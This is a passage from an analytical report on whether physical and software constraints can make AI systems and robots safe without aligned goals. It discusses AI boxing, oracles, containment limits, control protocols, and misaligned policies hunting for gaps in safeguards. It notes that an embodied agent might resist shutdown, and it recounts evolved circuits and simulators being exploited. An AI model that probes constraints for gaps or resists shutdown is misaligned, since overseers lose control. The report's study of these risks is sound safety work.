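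Covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use had much less effect than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 moved by about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

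The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, since it raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the treated group never encountered it. This does not fully explain the result, because participants with more predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but did not change their views more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also noticed a difference, rating the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and being less willing to keep using it.

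The study is good evidence that the surroundings of a conversation can limit persuasion, even when the model is very persuasive. The nurse's situation is different, because every request for approval opens a conversation about the outcome the policy is pursuing. Velez and colleagues also found that the share of the treated group exposed to the message rose from a third to 60% in three weeks after they added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform. Whoever controls the interface can create opportunities for persuasion, so a hospital would do better to have requests arrive on a form that the policy cannot redesign.

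### Boxes and question-answering systems

Writers have long debated whether such barriers could hold against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided proposals for controlling one into two classes. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises them as follows:

| Capability control: limit what the system can do | Motivation selection: shape what it aims at |
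|---|---|
| Boxing: contain it physically or limit its information, sensors and actuators | Direct specification: program ethical principles |
| Incentives: make it depend on rewards that people control | Domesticity: teach it to behave within certain limits |
| Stunting: give it inferior hardware or data | Indirect normativity: give it a procedure for choosing better moral rules |
| Tripwires: shut it down automatically at signs of danger | Augmentation: start from a benign system, such as a human brain |

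The columns do not quite match the division between environment and policy. Incentives, for instance, restrain a system only if it wants the reward and expects people to provide it. Domesticity is a trained habit rather than an external limit, so another policy could lack it.

Boxing can make an AI useless. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with an AI sealed in a cage that blocks all signals, which prevents it from doing anything useful outside as well as anything harmful. The best reply is that many useful tasks require only a limited ability to affect the outside world. The cart, for example, can deliver medicine without internet access or a top speed above walking pace.

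*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the paper's topics include physical security, which questions are safe to ask, and the system's manipulation of the people around it (social engineering). They also include utility indifference, which means designing a system's goals so that it has no preference about a particular event, such as being switched off. The paper concludes that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

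If people act on a system's answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, the system in effect chooses among 2²⁰, or about a million, courses of action, even though each answer carries only one bit. Limiting the number of bits restricts how finely the system can steer, but a single "yes" can still trigger serious harm.

The strongest case for question-answering systems rests on asking only for answers that people can check. If someone asks for the factors of a large number, they can check the answer by multiplying, whatever policy produced it. But this checks only correctness, and a correct factorisation can still break someone's encryption. Many of the most valuable questions, such as how to run an economy, have no equivalent check.

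### What undecidability rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues go further and argue that containment is impossible in principle. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts (eventually finishes) or runs forever. The containment argument builds on this theorem in four steps.

1. Assume that a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly determines whether program R, given input D, will harm people.
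2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I.
4. The procedure Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So no such procedure exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a containment strategy as one that blocks a program when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. Such a strategy must determine whether a program will cause harm, and they conclude that no algorithm can do this for a system general enough to simulate any program.

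The proof is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is itself pessimistic about confinement, notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. No procedure can correctly judge every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program, or every program in a restricted class, is harmless. The theorem also doesn't apply to a guard that sometimes refuses harmless programs. Such a guard could refuse everything, but a more useful one would run only programs with a proof of safety.

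Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but argue that these methods would not apply to a superintelligence, which would use a fully general programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. Their argument is strong only if the proof has to cover the policy. The proofs for the seL4 microkernel and for the cart's top speed are about the agent's surroundings, so they apply to any program the agent runs, whether or not it halts.

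Step 2 also requires a routine that harms people. If the system's body and environment contain no operation that can do this, the answer to Harm is "no" for every program. Constraints are meant to ensure this. The reply is weaker in practice, because very few operations are harmless in every context once a system deals with people.

An example from the paper shows that proof can succeed for a restricted class of programs. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, nobody knew whether the best known five-state program, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, was the champion. In 2024, an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state program runs longer and still halts. The proof came 35 years after that program was discovered, which gives little reason to hope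 that a large neural network can be predicted in the same way.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Even a constraint that holds may not replace an aligned policy, because it may permit too much or too little. Some engineers question the comparison itself. Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to a whole system and that accidents can happen when every part works as designed. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The jolt of its legs unfolding probably produced a signal that the software interpreted as a landing, causing it to shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. More reliable sensors or software would not have helped, because the fault lay in how the two interacted.

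Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply a similar idea to language models. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a malicious page. A model that sees only the message cannot distinguish it from legitimate mail, so it could prevent phishing only by refusing to write emails at all. Filters that examine the link are better placed to stop the attack. They also argue that would-be bioterrorists can find much of the information online but still have to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and spread it, so defences should concentrate on these later steps.

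They limit this argument mainly to misuse and name exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues for choosing the right level for each safety measure. The original argument is also weaker for an agent that acts on its own. A model that only writes a phishing email may lack the context to identify its purpose, but an agent that also builds the page and sends the link has most of that context. A policy that refuses this task would prevent harm that individual filters might each miss.

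Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that alignment alone is not enough and that extra investment in control would probably achieve more than extra investment in alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investment and policies. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly capability could grow in areas such as cybersecurity. Both mistakes weaken the case for relying on constraints, because people must maintain constraints and anticipate what they have to withstand.

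Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called for a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. This position on priorities does not imply that goals are irrelevant. Kapoor and several co-authors had already concluded in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) that, because alignment is unsolved, AI systems should not control critical systems autonomously.

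Much of the disagreement is over forecasts of AI capability. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent species. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to far surpass people and consider it lethally dangerous if its goals are wrong. If they are right, people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure, which makes resilience much less useful. If capability instead grows in steps that people can observe and respond to, defenders can repair constraints as they fail.

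### Bounded services and temporary constraints

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed limiting the tasks themselves. He describes a world of many AI services, each with a bounded job and limited resources and time to finish it. Even very capable services need not form a single agent with long-term goals of its own. A translation service, for instance, can translate better than any human without having any reason to acquire money.

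The idea fits the engineering evidence that narrow tasks are easier to constrain. But bounded services can have unbounded effects when combined. Suppose one service reads patients' records, another writes summaries and a third sends messages. None of them can leak a record alone, but a program that connects all three can, so someone has to constrain the connections too. Customers also tend to want a single assistant that handles a whole job, so competition encourages companies to remove the boundaries that make services safe.

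Bostrom argued that capability control could help for a while, but that people would eventually need to get a superintelligence's motivation right unless they meant to keep it confined forever. On this view, a constraint is worth having if it lasts long enough for researchers to solve alignment, and AI systems working under constraints might help them solve it.

This seems a reasonable use of constraints that will not last, but an aligned policy and a harmful one may look identical in a tightly constrained environment, because neither can do much damage. Years of good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how the policy would behave after someone removes the constraint. Researchers would need other evidence about the policy's goals before loosening the constraint.

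### When two layers multiply

Many engineers would use both constraints and alignment, treating them as independent layers. If each failed 10% of the time, independence would mean that both failed together only 1% of the time. But a bad policy often makes the constraint more likely to fail, in which case both would fail together more than 1% of the time.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a policy is misaligned. In tests with well-behaved policies, the constraint fails by accident 2% of the time, but it fails 50% of the time against a misaligned policy, which may look for gaps. The risk of misalignment and constraint failure together is then 10% × 50%, or 5%. This is 25 times the 0.2% that the test result would give. Greater capability would raise the 50% figure, while the 2% figure would stay the same or even fall.

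Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is much more accurate for the cart's top speed on a level floor, because a gear breaks about as often under one policy as under another, unless the policy can wear it out or tamper with it. The case for independent layers is therefore strongest for policy-independent properties and weakest for lists and human approval, where the same misaligned goals that defeat the first layer also lead the agent to look for a way through the second.

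### A body with something to lose

In all these positions, body and environment limit what a policy can do. A more speculative proposal is that they could also help form good goals. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that living things are vulnerable, because the world can damage their senses, limbs and decision-making, and mortal, because some states leave them permanently unable to act.

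A dead agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment (how much its actions can influence what happens) is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long time therefore has to look after itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it also has reason to look after others, who can help it, share information and keep more options open than it could alone. Because its control over its own body is imperfect, as is its control over others, it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a reinforcement-learning framework for testing this.

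The step from self-interest to care depends on needing others. Suppose that helping a neighbour uses up one unit of an agent's future options, and that the neighbour's help is worth three units if the agent ever needs it. Helping benefits the agent only if its chance of needing the neighbour's help is above one third. That chance may fall below one third as the agent becomes more capable and self-sufficient. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loss of dependence in whole societies. The proposal would be much stronger if care, once learned, continued after the need had gone, as it often does in people.

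A mortal agent may also resist being switched off. If it treats permanent shutdown as death, the self-preservation drive that is supposed to produce care also gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, connects values to hardware more directly. Kiefer argues that digital agents only simulate motivation, which would explain why they exploit flaws in their reward. On this account, real valuing requires a system whose physical fluctuations directly drive its thinking, so that the software cannot outlast the hardware. Such a system would be hard to copy, which would limit how far it could be scaled up. Kiefer concedes that genuinely motivated AI raises worries about self-interest, but replies that only a system capable of valuing can acquire human values. Even if this is right, digital systems could still be dangerous, since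 a policy without real desires can still drive a cart into a fire exit.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) also starts from biology but reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent needs drives of its own, rooted in self-preservation, and that these can lead it to avoid risk but also to seek dominance. He therefore considers perfect alignment unattainable and proposes aiming for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we expect from well-behaved people and trained animals. Even with people who meet that standard, societies lock medicine cupboards and limit how much one employee can spend without a second signature. They would have more reason to keep such limits on an artificial agent that met the same standard but could copy itself or work much faster than a person.

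## Robot experiments on what hardware secures

Experiments can partly show how much a body secures on its own. Some of the best-known evidence comes from roboticists who gave passive walkers a little power so that the machines could walk on level ground instead of only down a ramp. Other roboticists have crashed robot arms into dummy heads or let large AI models direct the arms.

### Three powered walkers

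*Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots powered by small motors or gas-driven muscles instead of gravity. The Cornell robot pushes off with one ankle as the other foot lands, and its control program has 68 lines. The Delft robot swings its legs with artificial muscles at the hip, using about 30 lines of code. Its slanted ankles turn a sideways lean into steering, much as a cyclist steers into a fall. The MIT robot, nicknamed Toddler, learned to move its ankles.

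Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport:

c = energy used / (weight × distance)

The Cornell robot weighs 125 newtons, walks at 0.44 metres per second and draws 11 watts, so the energy it uses per unit of weight and distance is 11 / (125 × 0.44), or 0.2. The figures for the other two robots come from *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (2005). An earlier draft by Collins and colleagues, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), compared a person with Asimo, a Honda humanoid whose motors controlled every joint angle at all times.

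| Walker | Mass | Cost, all energy | Cost, mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 12.7 kg | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft | 8 kg | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT | 2.75 kg | 10.5 | – |
| Asimo | 52 kg | 3.2 | about 1.6 |
| Person | – | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The Asimo figures are estimates based on its battery capacity, its speed and a guess at the efficiency of its gears. Only the Cornell robot used less total energy than Asimo per unit of weight and distance, although Collins and colleagues write that their robots use less energy than other powered robots. The Delft robot wasted most of its supply by letting compressed carbon dioxide down from 58 atmospheres to 6, and the MIT robot had a very light body but carried a computer that used a lot of power. The passive design's benefit appears in the mechanical work per unit of weight and distance, which for the Cornell and Delft robots was at most a twentieth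 of Asimo's estimated figure.

Before training, Toddler's controller held its ankles still, making it a passive walker that could descend a ramp but ran out of energy on level ground. The learning program used the body's lean and its rate of change to choose target angles for the ankles, and scored each step by how far it missed the intended gait. All trials took place on the real robot, which kicked itself into a random starting position each time. Training took as little as 10 to 20 minutes. When the experimenters erased the learned policy but kept the program's estimates of how good each state was, the robot performed well again within a few steps.

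This is good evidence that a suitable body can make a policy easier to learn, but the experiment did not compare the robot with one that could not already walk. The learning method also mattered, because learning was extremely slow without estimates of how good each state was.

### Stable walking off a table

*Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* (Tedrake, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) reports tests of two hand-written controllers on the robot Toddler. One rocked the ankles in a fixed rhythm, and any sizeable push ended the gait. The other sensed the body's lean and added roughly the same amount of energy to each rocking motion, which is how gravity steadies the rimless wheel. With it, the robot recovered from very large pushes. Both controllers ran on the same body, so the difference in stability came from the policy.

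Toddler's large curved feet gave it some default stability. Pushes that took energy out of the rocking often left it standing still, but large pushes forward or backward could make it fall.

The Cornell robot had much less margin for error. Even when well tuned, it started successfully on only about 30% of attempts. Its builders found only one foot design that worked, and about one part broke per day of testing. Once it was walking, it usually failed by walking off its narrow table or into a wall. Like the cart at the staircase, it could be stable and still go over the edge, because nothing in its design controlled its path.

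At 0.44 metres per second, the Cornell robot has only about 1.2 joules of kinetic energy, so it is unlikely to hurt anyone it bumps into. This low risk comes from its low mass and speed, so a badly designed walker with the same mass and speed would share it.

### Crash tests

Car makers estimate the danger of a blow to the head with the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = max (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

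Time is in seconds, acceleration is in multiples of gravity, and the maximum is over all intervals during the blow. In *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator*, Zinn, Khatib and colleagues applied this score to a model of two masses joined by a spring. For a PUMA 560, a widely used robot arm, moving at 1 metre per second, they calculated a score above 500. Lowering it to 100 would require a soft cover more than five inches (13 centimetres) thick.

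Measured scores were much lower. In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger tested a lightweight arm from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) at a car crash-test facility. In *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin describes striking a mechanical head with robots weighing from 15 to 2,500 kilograms. A 2,350-kilogram industrial robot scored 135 at 2.9 metres per second (a 1.2% chance of serious injury) and 246 at 3.7 metres per second (a 3.6% chance). When the same robot kicked a football at full joint speed, the ball flew only two metres.

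In the spring model, HIC rises with speed to the power of 2.5, and the two measurements fit this rule almost exactly. By the same rule, HIC would be about 9 at 1 metre per second, which is hard to reconcile with an HIC above 500 for a much lighter arm. A mix-up of units may explain the gap. With a 25-kilogram arm, a 4.5-kilogram head and a contact stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the spring model gives an HIC of about 2 if acceleration is in multiples of gravity, and about 630 if it is in metres per second squared.

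A low Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score does not make a robot harmless. Haddadin found that facial bones can break at typical robot speeds. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) calls such criteria inappropriate for robotics, since no robot exceeded their critical thresholds, and warns that larger robots can clamp a person before they can stop.

Because peak force in the earlier collision formula depends on the reduced mass, making an arm lighter helps more when the head is clamped. Cutting the arm's effective mass from 25 to 2.5 kilograms lowers the peak force on a free 4.5-kilogram head by about 35%, but by 68% if the head is against a wall. Zinn and colleagues built a two-joint arm with an almost tenfold reduction in effective inertia. They moved the large motors to the base and connected them through springs, leaving only small, fast motors at the joints. The arm also followed commands more accurately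 than it did with the base motors alone.

### An arm at full voltage

In *Safety Properties and Collision Behavior of Robotic Arms with Elastic Tendon Actuation*, Lens, von Stryk and Karguth (2012) simulated a collision closer to the worst case than most safety tests, which use a robot that is working normally. They applied the full supply voltage to the motors of a light four-joint arm, as a software or hardware fault might, and timed the motors so that the arm struck in a posture expected to produce the highest force. The arm hit an object as stiff as a human neck at about 6.3 metres per second. They repeated the simulated collision with different drives.

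| Position of the motors | Drive | Effective mass | Kinetic energy | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the joints | Stiff | 1.86 kg | 24 J | 822 N |
| In the joints | Elastic | 1.66 kg | 30 J | 700 N |
| Near the base | Stiff tendons | 0.52 kg | 2.1 J | 334 N |
| Near the base | Elastic tendons | 0.12 kg | 2.2 J | 179 N |

Moving the motors out of the joints made the largest difference. Elasticity alone reduced the peak by only 15%, but nearly halved it once the links were light.

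Lens and colleagues also added fuses that cut the motor current at 6.3 amperes, the lowest limit that left the arm usable. A fuse blew 3.6 milliseconds after contact with stiff tendons and 23 milliseconds after contact with elastic ones. The fuses did not lower the peak force in either case, because the moving arm already carried the energy of the impact. They did stop the arm from continuing to press with a force of about 80 newtons. Torque limits can therefore free a trapped person, but the force of the first impact has to be limited by low mass, low speed and soft drives.

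Zinn and colleagues reach the same conclusion about controllers that sense force and yield to it. Such a controller can make an arm feel light when pushed slowly, but it cannot react fast enough to soften an impact. They also note that a motor's contribution to effective inertia rises with the square of the gear ratio. For example, raising the delivery cart's ratio from 100 to 270 lowers its top speed but multiplies the motor's contribution by about seven, so the slower cart is harder to push back.

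A policy might build up more speed in an elastic arm by swinging it back and forth than by applying constant full voltage, because the springs store energy and let the joints move faster than the motors. Lens and colleagues left the search for the worst path to later research. They also simulated an empty gripper, but the policy controls what the arm picks up, and the arm can carry about 2 kilograms, more than 16 times its effective mass in the crash.

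### A shield between the model and the arm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large AI model that turns camera images and a written or spoken request into robot movements. It may choose objects well but respond too slowly to manage contact. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) therefore limits the model to proposing which object to handle, what stage the task has reached and how the arm should yield when it touches something. A separate program, the shield, determines 250 times per second what the arm does.

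The shield makes the arm respond to contact like an imaginary mass M with a spring of stiffness K and damping D:

M × acceleration + D × velocity + K × displacement = contact force

The model may propose new values at any time, which can be dangerous. A moving mass has energy ½Mv² and a stretched spring ½Kx², so raising M or K in mid-movement adds energy that no one supplied. Every proposal goes through the same steps:

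1. The shield clips M, D and K to fixed ranges. For example, M must be between 0.1 and 10 kilograms.
2. It enforces 2D − ΔM/Δt ≥ 4, where ΔM is the change in mass since the last update and Δt the time between updates. It raises the damping first and, if that is not enough, cuts the increase in mass.
3. It charges any remaining increase in M or K to an energy tank of the kind described earlier, and scales the change down if the tank runs low.

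Suppose the model outputs an increase in mass from 1 to 10 kilograms. With Δt at 0.004 seconds and damping at its maximum of 500, step 2 allows an increase of (1,000 − 4) × 0.004, or about 4 kilograms. This limit would be the same whatever produced the request. A separate monitor slows the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops it at 25.

Cao and colleagues fed the shield 1,000 adversarial proposals, and none led to a violation of the inequality in step 2. Without that step, 50.5% did. Step 2 enforces the same condition that the test checked, so the result mainly confirms that the code does what the paper's proof describes. The proof is stronger evidence because it covers every finite proposal, as long as the arm's speed and displacement stay within preset bounds and the arm follows the equation above between updates.

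Passivity does not limit peak force, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. They count a trial as safe only if it stays within limits on force and torque as well as passivity. In 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, PaCo-VLA succeeded most often, at 31.8%, but only 95.3% of its trials were safe. A simple rule-based controller succeeded in 25.5% and was safe in every trial. Neither violated passivity, so PaCo-VLA's unsafe trials were those that exceeded the force or torque limits.

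### The right force on the wrong object

In a second simulated study, Cao and colleagues changed the model's visual or audio input but left the shield in place. Each condition had 144 trials.

| What the model received | Correct task | Safe by the study's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Current images and instruction | 141 | 144 |
| Instruction naming the wrong object | 0 | 144 |
| Contradictory instruction | 0 | 144 |
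| Masked image | 0 | 144 |
| Outdated information | 0 | 142 |
| Nothing; random proposals instead | 0 | 114 |

The zeros partly reflect the scoring. A trial succeeded only if the robot did the original task, so a robot that obeyed an instruction naming the wrong object would also have been scored as failing. The experiment tested whether the robot was using the instruction and images or exploiting some regularity in the layout, and the results are good evidence that it was using the instruction and images.

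The last column matters more for safety. Every trial still counted as safe when the instruction named the wrong object, because the shield checks how the arm moves and has no information about what the user wanted. A separate wiping test shows the same limitation. A controller that set only the arm's response to contact completed all 144 wiping paths but chose the right surface and wiping style in only nine. PaCo-VLA got both right in 140.

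A robot model can also score as safe while failing its task. Octo, another model in the comparison, exceeded no limits but never completed the task. Adding a safety layer to a stronger model, π0.5, raised its share of safe trials from 87.5% to 95.8% and left its success rate at 26.4%.

On a real arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials. A controller with an energy tank succeeded in 18, and a shielded controller without the model's knowledge of the task in 11. No trial exceeded the warning threshold for force. With the larger plug of an electric-car charger, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 4. These physical trials support the claim that a shield doesn't have to make a robot less useful, but the tests with wrong and contradictory instructions were all simulated.

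### Testing the decisions

Google DeepMind combines the two kinds of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts, while lower-level systems handle matters such as avoiding collisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark to test this reasoning. It has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 AI-generated videos of accidents, and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms. When asked to point to objects it can handle, a model violates that limit if it points to a heavier one.

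In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likeliest injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The best models scored only 74% when they had to judge how a proposed action would affect the risk. GPT-5 did 40 percentage points worse at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did 27 points worse. The models were much worse at respecting the physical limits of the body they were supposed to control than at identifying injuries. Their violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, with the most errors on what a particular gripper can hold.

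Gemini 2.5 Pro also misjudged the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an accident by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk about a metre. In these tests, models only answer questions, so the results measure the knowledge behind a safe decision. A robot could still act unsafely even when the model's answer is correct.

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's model, released in July 2026, follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model halted a humanoid when a person was close and resumed work only when the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests to use its tools, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when unsure.

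The choice of model also affects how well an external check works. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety gate for the actions that a planning model proposes to a robot. Its results varied too much between planners for the gate to count as a policy-independent safeguard. Almost no unsafe actions passed with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, but 25 to 33 passed with GPT-6 Luna. Another 13 passed with Gemini 4 Argon, which had strong spatial understanding but sometimes ignored the safety rules.

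Even a careful planner may lack the information it needs. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an AI system improved the instructions and rules that guided a simulated robot arm. In all seven unsafe test episodes, the rear of the gripper's right finger made contact first. That part sits 12 millimetres below the fingertip when the gripper points straight down, but the robot's tools reported only the tip's position. The system accepted only facts that a tool reading supported, which excluded guesses but also the clearance that the finger needed. All seven episodes came from improved versions of the instructions and rules. The original version had none, although it also grasped objects less often. A sensor on the finger, or a tool that reported its lowest point, would give the planner information about this part of the gripper.

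### Whether learned robots still use their bodies

Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, call robots that run on large models "weakly embodied". In a typical system of the kind they review, the model outputs seven numbers three to ten times a second for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, each rounded to one of 256 values. These numbers don't include the arm's joints, weight or springiness, so the model can make little use of them. Even at ten updates a second, the force of a collision can peak and subside between two outputs.

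Hiding the details of the body lets researchers pool data from many robots and control several of them with one model. Hoffmann and Patni argue that the more a model represents the particular features of each body, the less the robots can learn from one another's data. They consider reinforcement learning on a single body, which is how Toddler learned, "inherently much more embodied", since the learner can try actions and sense the results.

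Their review covers work from 2022 to 2024, mostly with arms and grippers. Gemini Robotics 2 now controls a humanoid's whole body, including its fingers. According to the trade publication SiliconANGLE, it can adjust the robot's centre of gravity to reduce the risk of falls, so the policy does at least part of the balancing. Parada reports that a smaller version typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. This is indirect evidence that the model does not depend much on one body's natural motion, though a low-level controller might still exploit that motion. A more direct test would compare the mechanical work of a humanoid running a learned policy with that of a passive walker of similar build, as Collins and colleagues did with Asimo.

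### Switching off a robot that must balance

An industrial arm bolted to the floor has a simple response to almost any fault: cut the power and let the brakes hold the joints. A humanoid that stays up by constantly correcting its balance has no equivalent. Its body is an upside-down pendulum, and without corrections a small lean θ grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / √(h/g))

where θ₀ is the starting lean, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.9 metres, a lean of one degree reaches 45 degrees in about 1.4 seconds, even if the joints stay rigid. With slack knees, the robot collapses sooner.

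If the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules. The 3-kilogram robot in the earlier hand-collision example had only 3.1 joules of kinetic energy at its permitted speed. An energy tank would not include the energy from the fall, as with the dropped load.

Locked joints keep a robot upright only in some positions. A rigid humanoid can stand if both feet are flat on the ground and its weight is between them. In mid-step, its centre of mass may be beyond its feet, and then it topples. Gears that resist being turned from outside can hold a pose without power, but high gearing also adds inertia, which makes collisions worse. A light, springy robot is gentler in a collision but is likely to collapse when the power fails.

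Engineers therefore try to give humanoids the ability to stop safely. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, describes one method that predicts a fall more than a second ahead, another that chooses a self-protective way to land, and training that teaches robots to move so that they can stop quickly without falling. All of these depend on working sensors, software and power. When Gemini Robotics ER 2 safely stops a humanoid because someone has come too close, the model has to detect the person and a controller has to keep the robot upright. An emergency stop on a balancing humanoid thus depends on the software that may have caused the emergency, whereas one on a factory arm works under any policy.

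Some protections hold whatever policy the robot runs. A robot that falls where it stands cannot hit anyone farther away than its height, and a robot on a wide wheeled base can stay upright without power, though it cannot climb stairs. Making the robot smaller helps even more. A humanoid half as tall with the same proportions would weigh an eighth as much and release a sixteenth of the energy in a fall, about 34 joules, but it would struggle to reach a kitchen cupboard or help an adult out of bed.

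## Training experiments on learning under a constraint

Most of the robot tests above measured a finished policy. A policy that is still learning adapts to its constraints, because they affect which actions earn reward. It may learn to exploit a gap in a constraint or to rely on the constraint. It may also absorb the constraint, meaning that it keeps acting as if the constraint were there after someone has removed it.

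Suppose a filter slows the delivery cart near people, and the cart's policy learns from a reward for fast deliveries. In a simple model of such training, each action becomes more likely at a rate proportional to how far its reward R exceeds the average. Let z measure some trait of the actions, such as requesting full speed near people. The trait's average level z̄ then changes as

dz̄/dt = Cov(z, R)

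The covariance Cov(z, R) is positive if actions with more of the trait tend to earn more reward and negative if they tend to earn less. This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Applying it to constraints is this report's own step.

If the filter's camera misses people on the left, the cart saves time by passing them on that side at full speed, so the policy's habit of requesting full speed near people becomes more common. If the camera detects everyone, the filter slows the cart whatever speed the policy requests. Requesting full speed then earns the same reward as requesting a low speed, so the covariance between the habit and reward is zero and training has no effect on the habit. If the designers also subtract reward whenever the filter intervenes, the covariance is negative and requests for full speed become rarer.

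### Circuits that used the room

Some early cases of exploitation come from evolutionary search, in which a program tests many variants of a design, keeps the best and randomly changes them. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used this method to configure a chip with cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one using at most 100 cells. Thompson did not give it a clock, which is the regular pulse that synchronizes digital circuits.

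After several thousand generations, a circuit did the task well. Some of its cells were not connected to the output, even indirectly, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held those cells at a fixed value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also performed worse on another part of the chip and worked reliably only within a range of about ten degrees Celsius.

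Chip designers treat each cell as a switch that is on or off and affects only the cells wired to it. They can leave out coupling and temperature because they normally choose circuits in which these make no difference. Thompson's search was not restricted to such circuits, so this simplified description left out factors that affected the chip's behavior.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a board of transistors and programmable switches. Some of the successful circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating a wave themselves, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

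Lists of the board's parts and inputs would have included neither a radio receiver nor the computer across the room. This matters for plans to isolate an AI system by leaving out its network hardware, because a component can do more than its official function. Neither search was aimed at escape, and both found these effects by trial and error alone.

### Gaps in simulators and tests

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic et al., first released in 2018) collects similar stories. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, expecting them to walk or crawl. Some grew into tall, stiff towers that fell over. This is sound physics, as the tip of a falling rigid ten-metre pole hits the ground at about 17 metres per second. Sims had specified the forces correctly but had not considered that height stores energy.

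In another case, the simulator's physics was wrong. Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, with a penalty for excessive force. Some programs braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero, so a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft got a perfect score. The simulator's number format affected the outcome as much as the brakes did, but a list of physical effects would not include it.

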